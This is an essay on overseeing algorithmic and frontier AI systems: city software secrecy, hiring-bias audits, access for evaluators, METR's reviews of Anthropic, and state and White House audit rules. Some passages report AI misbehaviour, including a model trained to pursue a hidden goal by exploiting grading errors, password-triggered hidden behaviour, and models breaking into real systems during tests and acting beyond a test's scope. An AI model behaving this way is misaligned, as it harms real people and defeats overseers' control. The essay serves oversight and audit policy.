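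In the third case, the city itself owned the software it kept secret. New York's medical examiner had developed the Forensic Statistical Tool, which estimated the likelihood that a suspect's DNA was part of a mixture from several people. The office used it in about 1,350 criminal cases and resisted defence lawyers' requests for the code. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the office to give the code to one defendant's lawyers under a protective order that barred them from sharing it. Their expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations without telling the user, and wrote that its correctness "should be seriously questioned". The office maintained that the program was sound.

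The judge lifted the order at ProPublica's request in October 2017, the same month as the City Council's hearing on publishing source code. By then the medical examiner had replaced the tool. The order had protected the city's code for over a year. During that time, one defence team knew of a possible flaw that was unknown to people convicted partly on the program's results.

### What vendors say, and what a contract can require

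Vendors argue that disclosure would let competitors copy a product that cost a lot to develop. This is a good reason not to publish source code, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a court or an auditor, since companies that sue one another already exchange secrets under protective orders. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the law professor Rebecca Wexler objected to giving criminal defendants less access than a business rival would get.

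A vendor's trade secret may also be worth less than the vendor implies. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found that COMPAS predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend with about 65% accuracy, while a simple formula that used only age and number of previous convictions was about 67% accurate. Other commercial models may do better, but a city cannot find out without test results, which reveal little to a competitor.

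Vendors also argue, as New York officials did in 2017, that disclosure would create security risks and help people game the system. Neither is a good reason to withhold a study of how often fraud alerts are wrong.

A city has the most influence before it signs a contract, when the vendor wants the sale. Afterwards, staff depend on the product and the vendor can charge for every concession. Amsterdam drafted standard purchasing terms that use this early influence. They require the vendor to give the city enough information to explain the system to residents, and to show technical detail, such as code, to an auditor in confidence. The vendor can still keep its trade secrets from competitors, but it cannot use them as a reason to withhold this information from the city.

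A legislature can go further, as Idaho's did in 2019. Its law opens the data and documents behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection and stops the tools' makers from using trade secrecy to block a defendant's request for evidence. Some vendors may refuse to sell on such terms. That would be a real problem for a small town with few suppliers, but a much smaller one for New York, because most vendors would hate to lose its business.

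### Four kinds of access

Frontier developers own and run their models, so an overseer has no purchase contract to rely on and needs to know what kind of access to ask for. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds: querying a model, inspecting its internals, and seeing the documents, data and internal test results about it. Access to public documents is a fourth.

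| Access | What an outsider can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What the organisation says it does, and whether its statements conflict | Whether the statements are true, and what they omit |
| Querying the model | How it responds to the inputs tried | Why it responds that way, and what it does with other inputs |
| Inspecting its internals | How a simple model calculates a score; what a complex one can do after changes to it | How people use it, and what the organisation knew |
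| Company records and staff | Failed tests, incidents, and whether staff followed their own procedures | What nobody recorded or is willing to say |

Querying works well for a narrow tool and doesn't require access to its code. An auditor can send a résumé scorer 1,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, and a consistent gap in the scores would be strong evidence that the name affects the score.

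This kind of testing works less well for rare failures. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If it complied with one request in 1,000 on average, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The tester can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. But if users send a million such requests a day, a rate just under that limit still means nearly 1,000 failures a day. The estimate also assumes that real users ask in the same ways as the tester, and attackers deliberately ask in different ways.

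Deliberately hidden behaviour is even harder to find. If someone trained a model to misbehave only after a specific password of six lower-case letters, there would be about 309 million (26⁶) possible passwords. A tester who tried a million of them would have about a 0.3% chance of finding the right one.

An auditor with access to a system's internals can read a formula that has 20 weights, but nobody can read the hundreds of billions of parameters in a frontier model in the same way. The auditor can still train the model further to stop it refusing requests, to find out what it could do if someone stole it and removed its safeguards, and can study the patterns of activity inside the model as it answers.

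In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal, exploiting known errors in the software that graded its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data identified the goal. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The result supports Casper and colleagues' view that querying alone is not enough, though four teams are too few to settle much and the experiment does not show how much the weights and the training data each helped.

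Company records can show things that a model's weights cannot, such as that an engineer reported a problem in March and a manager ignored it until June. Producing records for an outsider can also uncover things the company missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set. Staff found the missing set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

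### Testing by governments

The British and American governments have relied on voluntary access. At a summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had still not let Britain's AI Safety Institute do so. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute's American counterpart that covered testing before and after release. The two institutes jointly tested new models from both companies that autumn. They are now called the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States.

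Government testers can see things that customers cannot. The British institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off and asked it to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, a practice it has since ended. The institute published its own report on 4 August 2026, so the public learned of the behaviour before Anthropic published its analysis in October.

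The incident is a good argument for outside testing, but it also shows the risk, because the test itself caused the damage. An overseer that receives a model without safeguards needs to contain it at least as well as the developer would.

Voluntary access also lets the developer set the terms. It can choose which version to share and how many days to allow, and it can decline if it expects an embarrassing result. The institutes have some bargaining power because companies want their expertise in subjects such as biological weapons, but they cannot force a company to grant access.

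Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If those are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, the Commission may require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and a provider that refuses access risks a fine. New York's task force had no comparable power, even over the city's own agencies.

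The Act's provisions on requesting information and evaluating models do not mention interviewing staff, so the office has to know which documents to ask for and have people who can interpret them. Some of its expertise comes from outside, and METR has a contract to help it with methods for assessing whether people could lose control of an AI system.

### Researchers without an invitation

Most people who test AI models have no agreement with a government or a developer. They open an ordinary account and look for problems, much as a journalist might test a city's benefits website. Developers' terms of service often prohibit the methods these testers need, such as trying to get past safeguards, and a developer can close the account of a researcher who reports unwelcome findings.

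*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to commit not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing in good faith and disclosing problems responsibly. It argues that fear of losing access discourages useful work. Developers can reasonably reply that a criminal could pose as a researcher. To address this, the proposal would have an independent party review who qualifies and would protect only research that follows disclosure rules.

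American law gives researchers partial protection. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics planned to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, and a federal judge ruled that breaking the websites' terms would not be a crime under the main federal hacking law. A company can still ban such researchers or sue them for breach of contract. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for people who bypass an AI system's protections to study it. One reason was that the obstacles they described came less from copyright law than from company terms and account bans, which only the companies or a new statute can remove.

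### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had some of the deepest access of any outside evaluator. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. The companies also gave METR the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which customers often see only in summary.

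METR's reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) show the limits and benefits of such access most clearly. Anthropic published the report in redacted form in August. In one part, the company argues that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developer did not intend, was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses that argument for METR, using the company's internal version of the report.

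Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their reasoning makes the reassurance much less durable, because a lack of capability protects people only until a more capable model arrives, while good safeguards might also contain next year's models.

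The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would have formed too favourable a view and had no way to correct it.

However, the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own internal report, so they could not check its claims against the company's logs. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. To its credit, it did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. But a veto can make a reviewer more cautious even if the company never uses it.

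Reviewers who can see the underlying material can find errors that are hidden in a summary. METR (2026) had access to non-public material when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, dated February. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Anthropic had used the survey as part of its evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR accepted that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

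In October 2026 Anthropic replaced these arrangements with much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. Sizov (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues. Anthropic can no longer veto what the researchers publish. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

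Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The writer SE Gyges (2026) had already rejected that comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, when the company's chief executive proposed embedded evaluators in September. Gyges objected, among other things, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This is still true under the October terms, because Anthropic has only promised to let METR stay, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

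Staff numbers matter too. Anthropic's search for incidents covered 481 million transcripts, and an automated first stage marked 9.2 million of them for closer examination. Six people, each reading one transcript a minute for eight hours every working day, would need nearly 13 years to read that many. Anthropic used Claude to read them. Outside evaluators will have to use similar tools, which means relying on AI, and perhaps on the company's own models, to find evidence about the company's models.

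### The price of confidential access

Confidential access keeps the weak points of safeguards from attackers and information about training methods from less careful developers who could use it to catch up. The evaluator can still tell the public whether the risk is acceptable.

But sharing secrets with an overseer gives attackers another place to steal them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for publicly available models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An overseer with the secrets of four or five developers would be a more attractive target than any city's technology office, so its budget has to include security.

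The greater harm is to public scrutiny. On 5 November 2026 METR published the first results of its deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Other experts would want to examine this disagreement, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether they would have interpreted it differently.

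Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This could be a safety reason, because faster progress elsewhere might be dangerous. But a company protecting its lead over competitors would give the same reason, and outsiders who cannot see the redacted passages cannot tell which motive applies. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. New York requires less disclosure from an agency that leaves a tool off its inventory.

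Someone with no stake in the company's success should decide whether such redactions are justified. Judge Caproni did this for the DNA software, first restricting the code and later releasing it. A regulator with access to the unredacted evidence could do the same for risk reports, and could put a time limit on each redaction. Evidence about a July 2026 model may be valuable to competitors now, but probably much less so two years later. Outside experts could still use it then to check whether the company and its evaluator had read the warning signs correctly.

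## Audits by outside auditors

An outside audit is an assessment by someone the audited body does not employ, and it always needs stated criteria. METR was able to warn that Anthropic's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold because Anthropic had written one down. New York City's Local Law 144, the first law to require outside audits of commercial algorithms, prescribed a calculation but did not define what result would be bad enough to matter.

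### What a bias audit calculates

An employer that uses a covered hiring or promotion tool must have an independent auditor test it every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. The tool's vendor can commission the audit and pass the summary to its customers, but the employer remains responsible.

The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement. They exclude anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. But auditors need no licence and can accept payment from the company whose tool they test.

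The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the highest rate for any group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

Suppose a tool advances 40% of white applicants, 36% of Asian applicants and 30% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.9 for Asian applicants and 0.75 for Black applicants. The auditor also calculates ratios for men and women, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

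Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 does not adopt this or any other pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4, keep using the tool and comply with the law, although ordinary laws against discrimination would still apply. By contrast, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), but it does not require annual testing for such effects.

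*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, points out that the New York rules also leave open whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. If a tool recommends men and women at equal rates and recruiters then reject most of the women but few of the men, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 1 for the tool but much lower for the whole process.

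### How a disparity can disappear

Many employers hire too few people for a meaningful test, so the rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. This is a sensible concession to small businesses, but pooling can hide the bias the audit is meant to find.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
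|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50 (women) |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 (men) |
| Pooled | 80 of 200 | 75 of 200 | 0.94 (women) |

At employer A, a woman is half as likely as a man to be selected, while employer B has a large gap in women's favor. Their pooled selection rates are 40% for men and 37.5% for women, so both employers can post a ratio of 0.94 without misreporting anything. A woman deciding whether to apply to employer A would learn nothing from that ratio about her chances there. The city could fix this by requiring any employer with enough applicants to publish its own figures beside the pooled ones.

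For tools that give each candidate a score, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates, and compares the shares. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that neither this measure nor the comparison of average scores in an earlier draft of the rules can reliably detect bias, because both ignore differences elsewhere in the range. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the shares is a perfect 1. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, it interviews no women.

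Applicants may also decline to state their race or sex. Suppose an audit finds that a tool selected 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 100 people didn't state their sex, and the tool selected 20 of them. If all 100 were women, the true ratio would be 0.73. The summary has to say how many people are in the unknown category, so a careful reader would see that data are missing, but nobody can recover them afterwards. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the reliability of data and the coverage of demographic groups among the difficulties they met. Both work for Eticas, a firm that sells software for these audits.

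The required test also covers only race, ethnicity and sex. A tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could get a ratio of 1 in each category. The ACLU of Florida calls the published audits "incomplete evaluations of bias and discrimination", and that seems a fair description even of the careful ones.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators, acting as job seekers, searched the websites of 391 employers for the two documents the law requires, an audit report and a notice telling candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the students found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices for 13 (about 3%).

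The study does not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them, and some may have had no covered tool. Others may have been in breach because they had never heard of the law, were still looking for an auditor, or had completed an audit and decided not to post it. A few may have posted the report where the students did not find it. Employers can also send the notice to candidates privately, so a missing notice is even weaker evidence of a violation than a missing audit.

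These cases look the same from the outside. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an investigator can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the rest are violating the law. Of the 373 employers without a posted audit, the number in breach could have been close to zero or close to 373. Only someone with the power to ask each employer what software it used could have found out. The city's enforcement department faced the same question and relied mainly on complaints.

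Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. Hiring tools in New York may treat groups fairly evenly, but employers' incentives suggest that bad results went unpublished. An employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.6 can publish evidence that a rejected candidate might use in court, or withhold it and risk a fine. Wright and colleagues put that fine at no more than $547,500 a year for a continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost a large company much more. The employer also has good reason to decide that the law never applied to its tool. The published ratios are therefore a self-selected sample and not a sound basis for judging hiring software in general.

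More audits appeared later. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. By early November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had collected 116 audits, which they believed were all that were publicly available. They describe "extensive challenges" in finding them, partly because the city keeps no central collection and each employer posts its own. Without a count of the tools the law covers, we can't calculate a compliance rate from these figures.

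Auditors were also unhappy with the law. Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. Auditors had trouble getting data from companies, and they disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Some interviewees would profit from stricter rules, but the complaint about data is plausible because most employers lease their tools from vendors, who hold the training data and the details of how the tools work. The law put its duties on employers, who often could not provide what a thorough auditor would want.

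New York's law created a market for algorithm audits and made some private information public. The published evidence cannot establish whether it reduced discrimination. Connecticut's legislature seems to have been unimpressed by the audits. Its 2026 law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's approach but requires only notices, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Employers there that test for bias can offer the results as evidence if they are sued, which gives them a reason to test but little reason to publish the results.

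### Frontier audits on paper

California and New York State require even less of frontier developers. California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they use outside evaluators, but a developer that used none for a new model could comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, does not require an audit either.

The EU's code of practice is more demanding. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. A company can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. The duty covers tests of the model, so an evaluator could complete them without learning whether the company follows its own security rules.

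Illinois passed the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers in July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins wrote that the duty has "no analog in California or New York law" (*Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). From 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is much more specific than Local Law 144 about what the audit involves:

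- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to people with expertise in frontier model safety.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
- The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes.
- The report must say whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and assess the developer's internal controls.
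- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

Unlike a bias audit, an audit under Illinois SB 315 determines whether the developer kept its commitments. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's commentary, presents this as a shift from transparency to verification, which is accurate but incomplete. As under SB 53, each developer writes its own commitments, so a company that promises only a feeble test for biological-weapons risks, and always runs it, can receive a report of full compliance. The assessment of internal controls may reveal some weaknesses, but the law does not require the auditor to judge whether the models are safe enough.

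The state also sees less than the auditor. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the redacted report, and the version they can request is redacted too. Legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some unredacted copies, because a separate clause exempts any it holds from public-records requests, but the audit provisions give it no right to one. The auditor may have to read sensitive material on the company's premises without taking copies or notes, which protects secrets but makes it harder for the auditor to show later how it reached its conclusions.

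### The White House deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could produce audits a year before Illinois does. Mascellino describes four layers of control in the two-page accord. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether it works. An independent board committee receives all of their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. President Trump told reporters that the agreement was morally binding.

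The September text had no dates. In early December the six signatories agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| By the end of | Each company has promised to |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | engage an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
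| January 2027 | adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 2027 | try to convene the independent board committee |

Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with one. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so two companies could adopt very different ones and both pass.

The order of the deadlines could also lead auditors to assess their own advice. Each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it must have standards to audit against, so the auditor might reasonably spend January advising the company on what those standards should say. A month before the dates came out, Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, wrote in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts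 of interest (Desai, 2026). Schellman sells these assessments and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but readers can see these omissions in the agreement itself. New York City's 2023 rules, despite their faults, barred anyone who had helped to build a tool from auditing it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies choose and pay their own auditors under Local Law 144, the Illinois law and the Accord. An auditor's desire to be hired again is a greater danger than outright lying. Illinois forbids a developer to tie the fee to the result, but the developer picks an auditor every year and can switch to a more accommodating one. Because there are so few frontier developers, an auditor can't easily absorb the loss of a client. A firm that audits five of them may lose a fifth of that business if one leaves.

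Some of the best evidence on the problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment in which some factories had an auditor assigned at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

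The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. A chimney is also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model might deceive its developer. Still, the experiment is a strong argument for taking the choice of auditor away from the company. Illinois law already lets the state charge large developers a shared fee for running the scheme. Legislators could extend that fee to cover audits and let the state assign the auditors.

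Voluntary proposals let the company choose its evaluators and try to limit the resulting bias. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September. It says that frontier companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. It also calls for each company to use several evaluation organisations and to let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Using several evaluators is a good condition because a company that hires only one can choose the most sympathetic, but will find it harder to get lenient reports from four.

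Anthropic has adopted similar criteria and says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Since December 2025, Accenture has also partnered with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. The partnership looks like the kind of other significant business that the open letter would rule out, although it may be a small part of revenue for a firm of Accenture's size. Illinois's law bans a "financial interest" but does not define the term, so the ban may or may not cover such a partnership.

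Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some critics also question evaluators' independence because of their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. An evaluator with that background may be more inclined to find danger than to flatter a client. But people with the same beliefs can miss the same problems, and many people at the companies come from the same circles. Disclosing these ties and using a mix of evaluators would probably work better than trying to find experts with no prior opinions about AI.

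### What an auditor can check a developer against

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but those standards don't cover how hard an evaluator should try to make a model misbehave before concluding that it won't. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), several of whom work for the auditing company BABL AI, carried out bias audits under Local Law 144 and then described the same gap in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. They wrote that auditors were "left to their own devices", so quality could vary and weak audits could give false reassurance.

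Lam and colleagues propose auditing only against public criteria that are precise enough for an auditor to say clearly whether a company meets each one. The auditor can test the system directly or verify tests that the company ran itself. Lam and colleagues prefer verification because they think people who run a test are badly placed to judge its quality. Their argument is good in principle, and verification is cheaper, but it depends on the company's records being complete. They may not be, as with Anthropic's missing set of transcripts, which turned out to contain a fourth incident. A frontier auditor should probably verify most of the company's tests and repeat a few of the important ones without saying in advance which.

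Missing evidence is a bigger obstacle in frontier AI audits than in hiring audits. A bias auditor with incomplete data may still have thousands of real decisions to count, while a frontier auditor has only indirect evidence about rare disasters, and that evidence goes out of date quickly. If a developer releases a major model every three months, an annual audit may mostly describe models that customers no longer use. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Some business audits already account for rapid change. Desai describes a new certification for AI agents whose technical tests are repeated every quarter.

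When evidence is weak, auditors can say openly how strong a conclusion it supports. Financial auditors distinguish reasonable assurance, where they have enough evidence to state that the accounts are fair, from limited assurance, where they have only found nothing to suggest otherwise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels for AI, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Labels like these would help readers distinguish a two-week review from a year inside the company, and would make it harder for a company to advertise the first as the second.

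Several bodies are now trying to supply the missing standards. California passed two bills in 2026, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that was involved in the bills. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering audits. A Virginia law orders a study of licensing.

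In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for the American brokers who fund it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by September. These companies have the expertise to write good tests and could do so faster than a legislature. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees the brokers' regulator and must approve most of its rules. Without a similar agency overseeing it, an AI standards body would let the audited companies decide together what counts as passing.

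### Whether to wait for standards

A developer could reasonably object to audits that begin before anyone has agreed how to do them. Early auditors may apply inconsistent tests, and a clean report from a weak audit can be worse than no report, because it discourages people from looking further. A poor first method can also become hard to replace. Vendors, employers and auditors in New York have built their products around the impact ratio, despite its gaps, and have little reason to want a better test.

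The history of financial auditing gives some support to starting audits before standards are settled. American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 made audits compulsory for many public companies before the profession had formal auditing standards. In 1938 investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of inventory and customer debts. Its auditors had never visited the warehouses, and accepted practice did not require them to. Within a year the accountants' professional body had told its members to check inventories in person and confirm debts directly with customers. Debating standards in advance would not have revealed that weakness, but investors lost money before it was found, and a frontier AI audit that missed something comparable could lead to harm far worse than financial loss.

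Local Law 144 was similarly instructive because some employers had to publish real audits, which let researchers show what was wrong with them. But those findings were useful only if they led to better rules, and the New York researchers had no power to change the audit method. The American accountants did have that power, and a federal regulator was investigating the scandal at the same time.

On balance, frontier audits should start now, because otherwise oversight will have to rely on developers' own claims for the next year or more. While audit methods are immature, each report should state the criteria the auditor used, what the auditor did not examine and what the company refused to show. Courts and regulators should not treat a favourable early audit as proof that a developer took reasonable care.

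The Accord's auditors should be in place at the start of 2027, a year before the Illinois duty begins, which leaves time for trial audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, so that they can find and fix problems early. Private trials would help only the companies that paid for them, but if the auditors published their methods, including the tests that didn't work, California's working groups could build on practical experience.

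## What the overseer may order

An auditor can report that a hiring tool favours men or that a model's safeguards are weak, but someone else has to make the employer or developer fix the problem. New York City has given four bodies in turn some responsibility for overseeing the algorithms its agencies use, and none has clearly had the power to stop an agency from using one. Most overseers of frontier developers cannot stop a model's release either.

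### The task force's successors

The task force could only give advice, and its chairs worked for the mayor whose agencies it was studying. One of them, Jeff Thamkittikasem, ran the Mayor's Office of Operations. On 19 November 2019, the day Mayor de Blasio released the task force's report, he signed an executive order creating the post of algorithms management and policy officer in that same office. The officer's job was to write guidelines, help agencies identify their tools and handle questions from the public, but it did not include rejecting a tool.

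Under the new arrangement, agencies submitted lists of their tools in 2020, which the task force had not achieved. But de Blasio had created the post by executive order, so the next mayor could remove it the same way. Mayor Adams did so in 2022 and gave its duties to the new Office of Technology and Innovation.

This could have strengthened oversight, since the technology office had far more staff than a single officer and agencies already relied on it for networks and security. But the office also builds and promotes software. In 2023 it launched an AI chatbot to advise business owners, while it was also supposed to question other agencies' AI.

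The same year, the Adams administration published an AI Action Plan with 37 goals. The technology office later said it had "addressed" 35 of them, but City & State could not establish which it had finished. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the Council's technology committee, called the plan "words on a page". A spokesman for the office replied that it had convened experts, published guidance and held listening sessions. Those were real steps, but agencies did not have to follow the guidance.

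In October 2024 the office told the committee that the plan and the annual inventory provided enough oversight, according to the New York City Council's account of the hearing. Officials did not want to write binding rules on fair and responsible use because the rules might go out of date. Julie Menin, then an ordinary council member, told them she found this shocking, according to citymeetings.nyc's *council member julie menin questions oti on ai governance and responsible use* (2024). The officials' worry is reasonable for a rule that names a particular statistical test, but it is a poor reason not to require agencies to test a tool before they use it, because such testing will remain good practice as software changes.

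### The GUARD Act's three laws

A year later the Council passed the GUARD Act, which gives the job to a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The first of its three laws creates the office to analyse agencies' tools, gather the public's views and carry out "corrective action", in the words of the New York City Council's summary. The second requires the office to set minimum standards for agencies that develop, buy or use AI affecting the public. Those standards cover subjects including fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation, according to Gutiérrez's announcement, published by the Council. The third requires the office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before deployment.

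Suppose the city's homeless services department wants to buy a score that predicts which families are likely to return to a shelter. The office would assess the score before staff began using it, compare it with the citywide standards and add it to the public list. If a mother believed that her family had unfairly lost help because of the score, she could complain to the office, which would investigate.

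This is a large improvement on Local Law 35, under which the department would fill in a form after it had started using the score. But if the office finds that the score is badly wrong about large families, it may not be able to stop the department from using it. The Council's summary leaves open whether "corrective action" means an order to stop or just a letter recommending changes. John Paul Farmer, de Blasio's former chief technology officer, told City & State that he would be watching whether City Hall empowered the office and gave it a role in approving tools.

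Darío Maestro, a lawyer at the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, complained to the Council before the vote that the bills did not specify the standards or give criteria for audits. Leaving such details to the office is sensible, because an office can revise a rule faster than the Council can amend a law. But agencies then have no standards to meet until the office starts work.

The public list may also have a gap. Tools already in use can no longer be assessed before deployment, so the 86 tools in the latest inventory could stay off the new list until agencies replace them.

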